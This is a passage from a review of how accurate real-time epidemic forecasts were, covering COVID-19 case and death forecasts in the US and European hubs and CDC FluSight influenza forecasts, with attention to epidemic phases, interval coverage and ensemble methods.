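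The simulations may also have contained information about the test seasons. One set came from models that other teams had prepared for the 2024–25 season. Modellers usually calibrate such simulations to recent winters, which would include 2023–24, the first test season. The retrospective forecasts also used corrected hospital data. Influpaint ranked fifth of 33 models for 2023–24 under these conditions, although its real-time forecasts that season had ranked near the bottom.

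The same trained model can use data from other states to fill in a state that has none. Lemaitre and Lessler hid the data for North Carolina and Illinois in turn and got plausible curves for both. But Florida had far more admissions than neighbouring states early in the 2023–24 season, and Influpaint couldn't reconstruct that surge from the later weeks.

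## Real-time COVID-19 forecasts across epidemic phases in the United States

The archive of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a stricter test than the retrospective studies above. Lopez and colleagues used it for the largest analysis of case forecasts by epidemic phase. Between July 2020 and December 2021, 67 teams sent the hub nearly 15 million forecasts of weekly cases. The researchers scored 9.7 million of them, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams that had covered enough places and at least half of the weeks. About 97% of the scored forecasts were for counties. The analysis by phase covers only the states and Washington, D.C., so it uses fewer than 300,000 forecasts.

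### How the study compared phases

Lopez and colleagues classified each state's weeks as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir by the effective reproduction number, as described earlier, using each Wednesday's estimate. In some states the number hovered around 1 mid-wave without a lasting change in direction, so they counted such weeks as increasing if they fell between two increases and as decreasing if between two decreases.

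Because the weighted interval score (WIS) grows with the number of cases, comparing raw scores between phases would be misleading. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each team:

$$\log \text{WIS}_{t,l,h} = \beta_0 + \alpha_{p[t,l]} + \gamma_h + f(\log \text{cases}_{t,l}) + \varepsilon_{t,l,h}$$

Here $t$ is the week, $l$ the state and $h$ the horizon. The term $\alpha$ is the effect of the phase $p$, $\gamma$ is the effect of the horizon, and $f$ is a smooth curve that lets the score rise with the number of cases. They standardised the scores and the case counts. From each regression they calculated the team's expected score in each phase at the average number of cases, which compares a rise with a nadir as if both had the same number of cases.

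Teams' scores in each phase were compared with the persistence baseline's average score over all phases, not with the baseline's score in the same phase. A team can therefore seem to forecast poorly during rises partly because rises are hard for every model, including the baseline.

### Accuracy in rises, peaks and falls

Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 did so for the nation as a whole. The results don't support Lopez and colleagues' statement in their abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline. Only the hub's ensemble and a model called LNQ-ens1 did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. Most models did better for large places than for small ones, probably because chance affects small counts more.

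Almost all the teams were overconfident. Some models' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of the outcomes, and no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36%. Coverage was worst when cases were growing fast, falling below 50% for the 95% intervals during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week intervals missed the count in more than half of the states and territories.

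Most models scored worst when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling, and did better at peaks and nadirs. They generally predicted too few cases during rises and too many during falls. In many of the periods with the worst forecasts, the ensemble and other models predicted the right direction of change but greatly underestimated its size. A model that extends the recent trend but gradually flattens it, like the small ARIMA model described earlier, makes both errors whenever the trend doesn't fade.

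Lopez and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted rises and falls. They counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest known count, meaning the team gave an increase at least a 75% chance. Most forecasts were too uncertain to count as predicting either a rise or a fall. Teams predicted rises more often for peak weeks than for weeks in the middle of a rise, which the researchers interpret as a failure to foresee the peak.

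That interpretation is only partly convincing. A team forecasting the peak week two weeks in advance is right to predict a rise, because the peak count will be higher than the latest known count. Most teams' forecasts for peak weeks were too low, although several teams overshot. One model that overshot was Karlen-pypm, which included data on circulating variants. According to Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include the hub's leaders, it followed upswings in cases fairly well but often predicted far too many cases near the peak.

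### How a flat forecast can win during a rise

As noted earlier, the flat baseline beat most teams during rises only because its intervals were wider. Suppose cases stand at 1,000 and rise to 1,500. The table scores three forecasts, each with a single 95% interval:

| Forecast | Median | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, narrow interval | 1,200 | 1,100 to 1,300 | 237 |
| Flat baseline | 1,000 | 400 to 1,600 | 187 |
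| Growth, wider interval | 1,200 | 900 to 1,600 | 112 |

The narrow growth forecast has a better median than the baseline but a worse score, because the penalty for missing a 95% interval is 40 times the distance between the observed count and the nearest end of the interval. With a wider interval, the same median would have beaten the baseline easily. Many teams could therefore have improved their scores during rises by widening their intervals to reflect their uncertainty, without predicting growth any better.

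A separate analysis, *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, also found widespread overconfidence. Sixteen of 22 models failed a test of whether outcomes fell within their forecast ranges as often as they should. But a hospital can't do much with a range as wide as 400 to 1,600 cases.

### Checks for revised and unusual data

Faulty data could have caused some of these errors, because states revised their counts and some reported a backlog of cases on a single day. Lopez and colleagues first removed every week whose count had been revised by 2 April 2022 (17% of all weeks) and ran the regressions again. They then removed outliers (about 3% of weeks), which they defined as counts that at least two of three detection methods placed outside the expected range, along with the week after each one. Neither check changed the main findings, so a few bad data points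 do not fully explain the poor results when cases were rising or falling.

These checks remove weeks from the scoring, but they don't undo the effect of bad data on the forecasts. A team that started from a misleading count could still have mispredicted a normal week three weeks later. The outlier methods also used only 21 days of data at a time, so they would probably miss gradual changes such as a shift to home tests, whose results never reached the official count. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that changes in testing and case definitions may have affected accuracy.

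### Why the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

The CDC had warned users about the intervals for more than a year before it withdrew the forecasts. On 25 November 2020, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) reported that more counts than expected had recently fallen outside the intervals. That week's ensemble predicted between 1.1 and 2.5 million new cases for the week ending 19 December.

In September 2021, the hub's organisers shortened the official ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks to two, and three weeks later to one. They also limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days. Reich and colleagues say they set no criterion in advance. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that coverage of the 95% intervals should never stay below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the horizons they dropped had broken this rule.

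The rule allows for a bad week or two because cases in different states tend to move together, so one unexpected change can push counts outside the forecast intervals in many states at once. Several bad weeks in a row, in more than one wave, suggest a problem with the models. Reich and colleagues noticed that forecasts three to four weeks ahead could look accurate for months and then fail for a sustained period. So they wanted to see good forecasts through the rise and fall of another wave before restoring the longer horizons.

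The forecasts did even worse in the next wave, Omicron. The last set the CDC posted, in December 2021, had the ensemble's highest WIS on record for the nation, the states and the large counties. In most places the reported count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon, including one week. Lopez and colleagues report that the CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month because of repeated periods of low coverage, though CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* gives February 2022 as the end date.

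The teams kept submitting forecasts. According to *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), a notice from the Department of Health and Human Services, officials would not summarise them again until they saw "sustained improvements in performance". The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in February 2023.

### LNQ-ens1, the most accurate case model

The LockNQuay team's model, LNQ-ens1, forecast cases best by most measures. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at each level: national, state and county. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a combination of two gradient-boosting models and a neural network. Each week the team set the three models' weights by hand, based on how well each had done the week before.

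LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it avoided two of the three growth phases in which coverage collapsed. This makes its results weaker evidence for machine learning than they look. The relative WIS allows for missing weeks, so the model's lead over others in the weeks it forecast is real. The regressions by phase don't allow for them. LNQ-ens1's result for rises comes only from rises before June 2021, while the hub ensemble's also includes Delta and early Omicron. The regressions adjust for the number of cases, but that doesn't remove other differences in how hard those waves were to forecast.

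The reason for its success is also unclear. Combining models can't be the whole explanation, because several other ensembles did worse. One component may have been unusually good, or the team may have used better data. The weekly choice of weights may also have mattered, in which case some of the skill came from the people running the model. The description in the hub's archive is too short to distinguish between these explanations.

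### Better results for deaths

Death forecasts did much better. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and 18 of them had a relative WIS below 1. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. It was the only model with coverage close to the target at both levels, and the only one that beat the baseline in every location. Its four-week-ahead forecasts also beat the baseline in every week of the study.

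The researchers then looked at places where deaths were changing quickly, in four waves: the South and Southwest in summer 2020, the upper Midwest in late autumn 2020, Michigan in spring 2021, and most of the country during Delta. The ensemble again predicted too few deaths when they were rising and too many when they were falling. In the waves they selected for North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In those for Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide.

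Cramer and colleagues chose these examples in hindsight, favouring states with unusually severe or early waves, so the coverage figures aren't typical of the whole period. However, they report similar patterns across a larger set of waves. Death forecasts therefore had the same weakness as case forecasts, but it affected them less.

The two studies cover different periods, and the one on deaths ends before Omicron, which could make deaths look easier to forecast than they were. Reich and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same hub's ensembles up to September 2021. At one week ahead, the 95% intervals for cases, hospital admissions and deaths all had coverage between 89% and 92%. At four weeks, coverage was still 88% for deaths but below 80% for cases. The ensemble's advantage over the baseline also grew with the horizon for deaths, from 33% to 47%, but shrank for cases. European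 forecasts show a similar gap between cases and deaths.

### Why deaths are easier to forecast than cases

Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases. In a simple model, the expected number of deaths in week $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_t] = f \sum_k q_k\, y_{t-k}$$

where $y$ is the number of reported cases, $f$ is the number of deaths per reported case, and $q_k$ is the probability that a death enters the records $k$ weeks after the case. Suppose there are two deaths for every 100 reported cases, all exactly three weeks later. If the last three weekly case counts were 20,000, 40,000 and 30,000, then the next three weeks will bring 400, 800 and 600 deaths. The forecaster can see the peak in deaths before it happens, because the peak in cases has already passed. Only the fourth week requires a forecast of cases.

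Case forecasters have no equally dependable early signal. Reich and colleagues report that digital surveillance data improved case forecasts slightly, but mostly in stable periods, and the benefit often disappeared when cases rose quickly.

The lag also helps to explain why more models beat the baseline at longer horizons. Last week's deaths are a good guide to next week's, so the baseline is hard to beat one week ahead. At four weeks, the baseline is badly out of date, but recent cases still help predict deaths. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, found that no team's death forecasts beat a simple statistical benchmark at one week, but some did at three and four weeks. Of the models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 11 had a lower average WIS than the baseline at one week and 19 did at four.

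In practice, the delays vary from person to person, and the number of deaths per reported case changes with testing, vaccination and new variants. If the share of infections that are reported falls by half, a model that ignores this will predict half as many deaths as it should, even if the virus is just as deadly. The delay that makes deaths predictable also makes them a later warning than cases. Most of the infections behind next week's deaths have already happened, so health officials can do little to prevent those deaths.

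Even the death forecasts were not reliable at turning points. When the CDC stopped publishing them in March 2023, its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2023) warned readers not to use them for decisions about whether or when a trend might change rapidly.

### Phases and model types in hub data

The hub's data are strong evidence about how epidemic phases affect forecasts, because many teams with very different methods forecast the same weeks, and most of them made the same errors in rises and falls. Bad settings are unlikely to explain errors shared by so many teams.

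The same data are much weaker evidence about which type of model is best. Chharia and colleagues sorted 51 case models into types and compared the percentage errors of their four-week-ahead forecasts in four waves. Ensembles had the largest errors in summer 2020 and the smallest in the following autumn and winter. The researchers conclude that no type is inherently better than the others, and report that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast that cases would stay constant.

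The comparison has two problems. It included any model that had forecast at least a quarter of the dates, so the models were scored on different weeks. The model that appeared best, with an error of 5%, had forecast only a short stretch in which the trend never changed direction. The categories are also loose. The ensembles include the hub's flat baseline, and a neural network from Microsoft is listed among the epidemiological models.

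For deaths, too, the best models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated included both mechanistic and statistical ones. Four of the seven best individual models used data beyond cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The leading models also changed between spring 2020, summer 2020, winter 2020–21 and the Delta period. Only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes, a model from the University of Massachusetts, ranked in the top three in three of those four periods. A health authority that chose the best individual model from one wave could easily have found that it did worse in the next. The ensemble was a safer choice, although a version that gave more weight to recently successful models did no better on cases.

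Researchers can learn more about causes if they take archived forecasts and change one thing. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, did this with the hub ensemble's forecasts of hospital admissions from June 2021 to May 2023. Most statistical models have no mechanism that makes an epidemic run out of susceptible people, so the researchers added one. They multiplied each forecast $\hat{y}$ by a factor that shrinks as the predicted total grows:

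$$\tilde{y}_{t+k} = \hat{y}_{t+k}\, e^{-\theta \sum_{i=t}^{t+k} \hat{y}_i}$$

The number $\theta$, which they estimated from the errors of earlier forecasts, controls how strong the correction is. If $\theta$ is 0.00005, the last forecast shrinks by 18% when the forecasts add up to 4,000 admissions and by 33% when they add up to 8,000. The correction therefore has the most effect when a model predicts a large wave.

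The correction reduced the ensemble's error by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks. Nothing else about the forecasts changed, so the improvement must come from the correction. This is much clearer evidence than a comparison between two teams, although Gibson and colleagues designed their method after the waves had passed. The correction also needs data from a past slowdown. In their simulated epidemic, the estimate of $\theta$ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the method gave no early warning of the first peak.

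## Real-time COVID-19 forecasts across countries

The US hub's forecasts cover only one country, so they can't show whether a model that works there would work elsewhere. Testing that requires the same models to forecast several countries at once. Thirteen teams from five countries did this on a small scale in autumn 2020 by sending weekly forecasts for Germany, Poland or both to a joint hub.

In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021), Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues scored forecasts under a protocol they had deposited on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they couldn't choose a flattering score or test period afterwards. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), the same group applied the protocol to 15 models from January to April 2021.

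### Germany and Poland in two waves

Cases rose steeply in Poland and Germany in October 2020. They peaked in Poland in mid-November and then fell, while in Germany they levelled off in November and rose again in December. The table gives the ratio of the average weighted interval score (WIS) of the hub's median ensemble to the persistence baseline's, so a figure below 1 means the ensemble did better. It also gives the number of weeks in which the outcome fell inside the ensemble's 95% interval.

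| Forecast | WIS ratio, autumn 2020 | Inside 95% interval | WIS ratio, early 2021 | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, 1 week | 0.62 | 9 of 10 | 0.59 | 12 of 12 |
| German cases, 2 weeks | 0.98 | 7 of 9 | 0.73 | 10 of 12 |
| Polish cases, 1 week | 0.49 | 9 of 10 | 0.45 | 12 of 12 |
| Polish cases, 2 weeks | 0.70 | 6 of 9 | 0.72 | 10 of 12 |
| German deaths, 1 week | 0.51 | 8 of 10 | 0.54 | 12 of 12 |
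| German deaths, 2 weeks | 0.42 | 7 of 9 | 0.43 | 12 of 12 |
| Polish deaths, 1 week | 0.54 | 10 of 10 | 0.62 | 12 of 12 |
| Polish deaths, 2 weeks | 0.55 | 9 of 9 | 0.50 | 12 of 12 |

The ensemble clearly beat the persistence baseline almost everywhere. The exception was German cases two weeks ahead in autumn 2020, where it was hardly better. Its average WIS was about 25,000 in both Germany and Poland, but the baseline scored about 25,500 in Germany and 35,100 in Poland. German cases were flat for roughly half the study, which suits persistence. Differences in relative scores between two countries may therefore reflect how well persistence happened to fit each curve.

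In the first half of November, most models predicted further growth in Germany while cases levelled off, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules. In Poland, forecasts were also too high just after the peak, but most models had adjusted a week later. Beyond two weeks, almost no model in either country predicted cases meaningfully better than persistence, but several still did so for deaths.

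Forecasts of German deaths had a different problem. Several models predicted that deaths would soon level off because total cases were flat in November. But cases kept rising in the oldest age groups, who are most likely to die, and most of the models didn't account for age. Deaths then exceeded the forecasts for several weeks in late November and December. Total cases alone couldn't show that the number of deaths per reported case had changed.

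### Models from home and abroad

Some teams forecast only their own country, and others applied one method to many. This table gives each model's average WIS one week ahead in autumn 2020, again divided by the baseline's:

| Model | Team's country | German cases | German deaths | Polish cases | Polish deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epi1Ger | Germany | 0.44 | 0.85 | – | – |
| MOCOS-agent1 | Poland | – | – | 0.50 | 0.53 |
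| ITWW-county_repro | Germany and Poland | 2.22 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 1.76 |
| EpiNow2 | United Kingdom | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | United States | 1.80 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| DELPHI | United States | 2.23 | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

Among models with enough forecasts to score, a local model had the lowest WIS for German cases and Polish deaths, and the British EpiNow2 had the lowest for German deaths and Polish cases. EpiNow2 is a renewal model with no special information about either country. Its results varied widely, from 61% less error than a persistence forecast on Polish cases to only 5% less on Polish deaths. ITWW-county_repro, which has local authors in both countries, did badly on most targets because its intervals were far too narrow.

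The scores of the two American models understate how well they forecast, because the models missed some weeks and the protocol gave each missed forecast the worst score that any model got that week. All the scores are averages of only ten forecasts, so one bad week can change the ranking.

Local teams did have one clear advantage. On 24 November the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to the record. Two Polish teams allowed for this in their forecasts, and Bracher and colleagues report that the other teams didn't.

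### The Alpha variant and Poland's April peak

In late February 2021, the Alpha variant pushed cases up again in Germany and Poland. It had already done so in Britain and Denmark, but Germany and Poland had sequenced too few samples to know how far the variant had spread. Most models kept forecasting a decline until the rise appeared in the counts.

On 15 February, only ITWW-county_repro predicted an upturn in Germany. It extends recent trends county by county, and cases had already begun to rise in a few states. But it had also wrongly predicted upturns earlier in the decline, so this one may have been partly luck. Another team added the Alpha variant to its model on 1 March, and its forecasts went from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic.

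Poland's peak in early April is better evidence that local knowledge improves forecasts. Two Polish models that simulate individual people, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, predicted the downturn while the ensemble and most other models predicted further growth. Their teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions on 27 March, and had learned from earlier Polish restrictions how large the effect might be. Two weeks ahead, MOCOS-agent1's average WIS for Polish cases was 30% lower than the ensemble's. At one week it was 13% higher, so the model beat the ensemble only at the horizon where the new restrictions mattered. But this is a single turning point, and the teams explained their success afterwards.

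The ensemble's better relative score for German cases in early 2021 needs careful interpretation, because cases followed long upward and downward trends, which makes persistence easy to beat. The researchers also used a second simple baseline, which continues the latest growth rate if the last three counts all moved in the same direction. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble's WIS was 27% lower than persistence's but only 13% lower than the second baseline's.

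Across both periods combined, the ensemble did not predict cases three and four weeks ahead better than a persistence forecast. At four weeks, its 95% prediction intervals contained 13 of 19 observed case counts in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. For deaths, coverage was close to 95% even at four weeks.

### Thirty-two European countries

The European hub extended the comparison to the whole European Union, the United Kingdom and four other countries. Between 8 March 2021 and 7 March 2022 it received forecasts from 48 models. Sherratt and colleagues scored 29 of them and the ensemble, separately for each country, target and horizon.

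The ensemble's median relative WIS was 0.71, and the middle half of its scores ran from 0.61 to 0.88. The participating models had a median of 1.04, with the middle half between 0.82 and 1.36. The typical model was therefore slightly worse than persistence, although the ensemble of these models was much better.

The ensemble's median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths. Its case intervals had about the right coverage at one week and were increasingly overconfident after that, while its 95% intervals for deaths had accurate coverage at all four horizons. These results closely match those from the United States, which suggests that the difference between cases and deaths isn't specific to US reporting.

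The ensemble was also a fairly safe choice across countries. Two weeks ahead, it beat at least three-quarters of the models in 25 of the 32 countries for cases and in 30 for deaths. It beat every model in 12 countries for cases and in 26 for deaths. But this was easier where there were fewer models to beat. Up to 15 scored models forecast German cases, whereas only six forecast Finnish deaths two weeks ahead. These figures compare the ensemble only with other models in the same country, so they don't show where its errors were largest.

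Vaccination and the Delta and Omicron variants arrived during the year, at different times in different countries. Sherratt and colleagues compared the forecasts with the counts by eye and found that they worked well in stable periods but poorly around turning points, especially at longer horizons. Models differed widely in how they accounted for the new variants, so the ensemble's forecast ranges became very wide.

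The scores may also be somewhat too good because the researchers left out forecasts around any count that a later data release changed by more than 5%. This prevents bad data from distorting the comparison, but it also removes some of the weeks that were hardest to forecast, probably more of them in countries with unreliable reporting.

How the hub combined the forecasts mattered more than many of the differences between models. Sherratt and colleagues recalculated the whole year's ensemble in several ways and scored each version against the baseline, where lower is better. For deaths one week ahead, the mean of the models' forecasts scored 1.81 times the baseline, and the median scored 0.61 times. For cases one week ahead, the mean was slightly better than the median, at 0.61 against 0.64.

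### Choosing the best models in each country

If some models were reliably better in a country, an ensemble of those models should beat an ensemble of all the models. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this on the hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. On each forecast date, they selected the three, five, eight or ten models that had scored best in each country over the previous four weeks, using only outcomes known by then.

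Averaged over the five countries, the selected ensembles did about as well as the median of all available models. Selection helped in some countries and hurt in others, with no consistent pattern. It helped most for Polish cases, but Becker and colleagues found nothing unusual about the selected models there and suspect the improvement was due to chance. They attribute the overall result to model performance changing over time, which makes a model's success last month a poor guide to its success in the next two weeks. The organisers of the German and Polish studies also tried giving more weight to recently successful models, but the weights fluctuated and the forecasts didn't improve.

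Becker and colleagues also built ensembles from every combination of models with enough forecasts in common. Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble size from two models to about four. Nearly all ensembles of four or more models beat persistence. Mixing mechanistic and statistical models had no clear advantage over combining models of one type, though there were few single-type combinations to compare. Some small ensembles beat the full one, but the selection experiment gave no way to identify them in advance.

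This result is useful to health agencies because four to six decent models are much easier to recruit than thirty. The same number may not be enough elsewhere, because the five countries were chosen for their high participation and no model in the pool was clearly poor all year.

### Do models built for one country do better?

The most direct test of local specialisation also uses the European hub. In *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025) compared 47 models, some built for a single location and others for several. They scored 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths from March 2021 to March 2023, using the WIS on a logarithmic scale.

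A simple average would be misleading. Suppose every model scores 0.2 in Germany and 0.4 in a small country with erratic reporting. A model that covers only Germany averages 0.2, and one that covers both countries averages 0.3, even though the two are equally good in Germany. The researchers therefore used a generalised additive mixed model, a regression that adds up several influences on each score and allows some of them to be curves. In outline, for model $m$ in country $c$ and week $t$ at horizon $h$:

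$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{type}} + \delta\,\text{single}_m + f(\text{incidence}_{c,t}) + \tau_{\text{trend}} + g(h) + k_c(t) + u_m + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of the model's type and $\delta$ is the difference between single-location models and the rest. The curve $f$ adjusts for the level of incidence, $\tau$ for whether counts were rising or falling, and $g$ for the forecast horizon. The term $k_c(t)$ lets each country become easier or harder to forecast over time. The offset $u_m$ covers anything else that makes a given model better or worse than average.

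The last term, $u_m$, strongly affects the conclusion. One model may contribute thousands of forecasts, and without $u_m$ the regression would treat each as independent evidence about single-location models. With $u_m$, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of models, which is only 47.

Some types of model seemed better than others before adjustment, but there was little systematic difference afterwards. Single-location models kept a slight advantage, which the researchers call "a weak signal", and much of the variation between models remained unexplained.

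An earlier draft of the study, *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, covered only deaths, with 39 models. Its abstract makes a stronger claim, that models for one or two countries seemed better on average and more consistent. The draft also recommends using information from the local context. The team's notes on the draft give the claim less support, because neither the type of model nor the number of countries had a substantial effect in the full regression.

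A difference appeared only in a check that left out $u_m$, and only when the data included forecasts around anomalous counts. With those forecasts, the p-value was 0.02, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if there were no real difference. Without them, it was 0.39, though they made up only 9,864 of the 88,141 scores. The researchers had included them because local forecasters might be better at anticipating or adjusting for oddities in the data, as the two Polish teams did in November 2020. That is plausible, but the regression without $u_m$ overstates the evidence for it.

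Even a solid advantage wouldn't prove that specialising in one country improves forecasts, because teams choose what to forecast. A group that models only its own country may have contacts in the health ministry, access to unpublished data and more time for each forecast, while a group that covers 32 countries may be running an automatic program that nobody checks country by country. The regression can adjust for how hard Germany is to forecast, but not for why a team chose it. A better test would have one team forecast the same country with and without local tuning, much as the Cyprus experiment kept the model fixed and varied its training data.

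### One method for 81 countries

Bhatia, Parag and colleagues at Imperial College London deliberately used the same simple method for every country. *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* evaluates their own forecasts of daily deaths in 81 countries from March to November 2020. They averaged three models that estimate the reproduction number mainly from recent deaths, and assumed the same delay from symptoms to death in every country. As with growth rates, unreported deaths don't affect the trend if their share stays constant.

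The 95% intervals for one-week-ahead forecasts contained 89% of the observed counts. The average error was 0.4 times the observed count at one week and 2.6 times at four weeks, although a few very large errors inflate the four-week average. In 66% of the four-week forecasts, the error was smaller than the observed count.

Bhatia and colleagues also compared the one-week forecasts with a no-change forecast, the average of the last ten days. They grouped the weeks by the probability that the reproduction number was above or below 1, using "definitely" for a probability above 95% and "likely" for one between 75% and 95%.

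| Phase | Weeks in which the model did better than no change |
|---|---|
| Definitely growing | 74% |
| Likely growing | 31% |
| Indeterminate | 25% |
| Definitely decreasing | 77% |

The model's forecasts were useful when an epidemic was clearly growing or shrinking. When the direction was uncertain, as it is at a turning point, they were worse than a forecast of no change.

Forecasts of the phase four weeks ahead matched the later classification in only 29% of weeks. Across all horizons, only 15% of the wrong predictions pointed the opposite way, so Bhatia and colleagues consider the forecasts a reliable guide to direction. But many of the other wrong predictions were "indeterminate" or "likely stable", which can't point the opposite way.

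The Imperial team took part in the German and Polish study, which provides an independent check on its forecasts. One week ahead, the team's death forecasts had a WIS 26% lower than persistence in Germany and 13% lower in Poland, compared with 49% and 46% lower for the hub's ensemble. The team's 95% intervals contained only five of ten outcomes in Germany and seven of ten in Poland. Intervals with good average coverage across 81 countries can therefore still be much too narrow in one of them.

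### Errors by world region

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compares seven models from different groups by their median percentage error in cumulative deaths in each region. The researchers are on the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) team, which built one of the seven models, but they published their data and code.

For forecasts made in July 2020, six-week errors were largest in sub-Saharan Africa (24.7%) and in Latin America and the Caribbean (21.6%). For forecasts made in October, they were largest in Eastern Europe and Central Asia (29.8%), where a large winter wave was about to begin. The differences between regions therefore partly reflect differences in epidemic phase.

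The choice of score adds to this effect, because the percentage error on a cumulative total depends on how much of the total is new. If most of a country's deaths came in spring 2020, a bad forecast for autumn could still show a small error. In much of Eastern Europe, winter deaths far outnumbered earlier ones, so an equally bad forecast produced a large error.

Timing errors were also large. The predicted date of the peak in daily deaths was typically off by 8 days in forecasts made one week before the peak and by 29 days in those made eight weeks before. Forecasts were only slightly better for later peaks, with a typical error of 16 days, compared with 19 for first peaks.

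In the months before October, several models had drastically overestimated deaths in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The IHME researchers point out that many models were first calibrated on the early epidemics in China, Europe and the United States. These models may have transferred poorly to other countries. However, many deaths in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were never officially counted, so a forecast that was too high for reported deaths may have been closer to the real number. Official death counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

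This uncertainty matters most in low-income countries, and real-time evidence about them is scarce. The American and European hubs include no low-income countries. The seven international models covered between 27 and 178 countries, but their published errors are averages over broad regions. Bhatia and colleagues forecast deaths only in countries with evidence of sustained transmission, and countries that record only a small share of their deaths are less likely to provide that evidence.

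## Forecasts of influenza and other winter infections from season to season

Influenza returns most winters, so forecasters can train their models on many past epidemics and test them on each new one. COVID-19 forecasters had neither advantage in 2020. The longest series of real-time tests comes from FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge that the CDC started in the 2013–14 season.

### A new target after COVID-19

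*Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, says that in the early 2010s most groups published their influenza forecasts months or years after the season and used different targets and scores. FluSight had them forecast the same targets at the same time. In the first challenge, nine teams forecast the start, duration and intensity of the season. The paper on the results of the CDC's *Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* reports that short-term forecasts were reasonably accurate, but that no team got every milestone right.

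*Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* describes how the teams forecast influenza-like illness for the nation and ten regions in later seasons. The CDC skipped the 2020–21 season, when very little influenza circulated. By then COVID-19 had made influenza-like illness hard to interpret, and in 2021–22 the CDC changed the forecast target to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza.

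The new counts measure influenza more directly, but the teams had little past data to train their models on because most hospitals did not have to report these counts until 2 February 2022, partway through a season. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored forecasts from the first two seasons with the new target. They left out forecasts made before 21 February 2022 to limit the effect of the reporting change.

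### Two seasons with unusual timing

Influenza came late in 2021–22, with a second wave from February to June. The next season it came early. Admissions rose steeply from October 2022, peaked at 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. The table shows how the FluSight ensemble, the median of the teams' forecasts, did in each season:

| FluSight ensemble | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
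|---|---|---|
| Relative WIS | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 95% interval coverage, 1 week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| 95% interval coverage, 4 weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |
| Coverage in the worst week, 1 week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Coverage in the worst week, 4 weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

Relative WIS improved from 2021–22 to 2022–23, while coverage got worse. Both can happen at once because a baseline that repeats the latest count is easy to beat when counts rise and fall steeply for many weeks. Twelve models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline in 2022–23, compared with six the season before. Yet in the ensemble's worst week, the count fell outside the four-week-ahead prediction interval in 85% of the states and territories. The ensemble's largest errors that season were for the weeks ending 26 November (one week ahead) and 3 December (four weeks ahead), close to the national peak.

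Only one model, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, had 95% intervals with coverage above 80% while admissions rose and peaked that winter. As its name indicates, it used people's judgement. Mathis and colleagues left it out of the full ranking because it submitted too few forecasts.

Models that did well in one season mostly did well in the next. Ten individual models qualified in both seasons, and the rank correlation between their relative WIS in the two seasons is 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation falls to 0.66 without the two models that came last both times. These results are more encouraging than those for COVID-19 in Europe, where a model's success in one month poorly predicted its success in the next. But the best model of 2022–23, the mechanistic model MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had a relative WIS of 0.61 that season after doing slightly worse than persistence the year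 before, at 1.02. CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model, was the only one to beat the ensemble in both seasons.

### Ten seasons of FluSight

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared types of models over ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models when the target was influenza-like illness. Since the target changed to hospital admissions, no type has been consistently better. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

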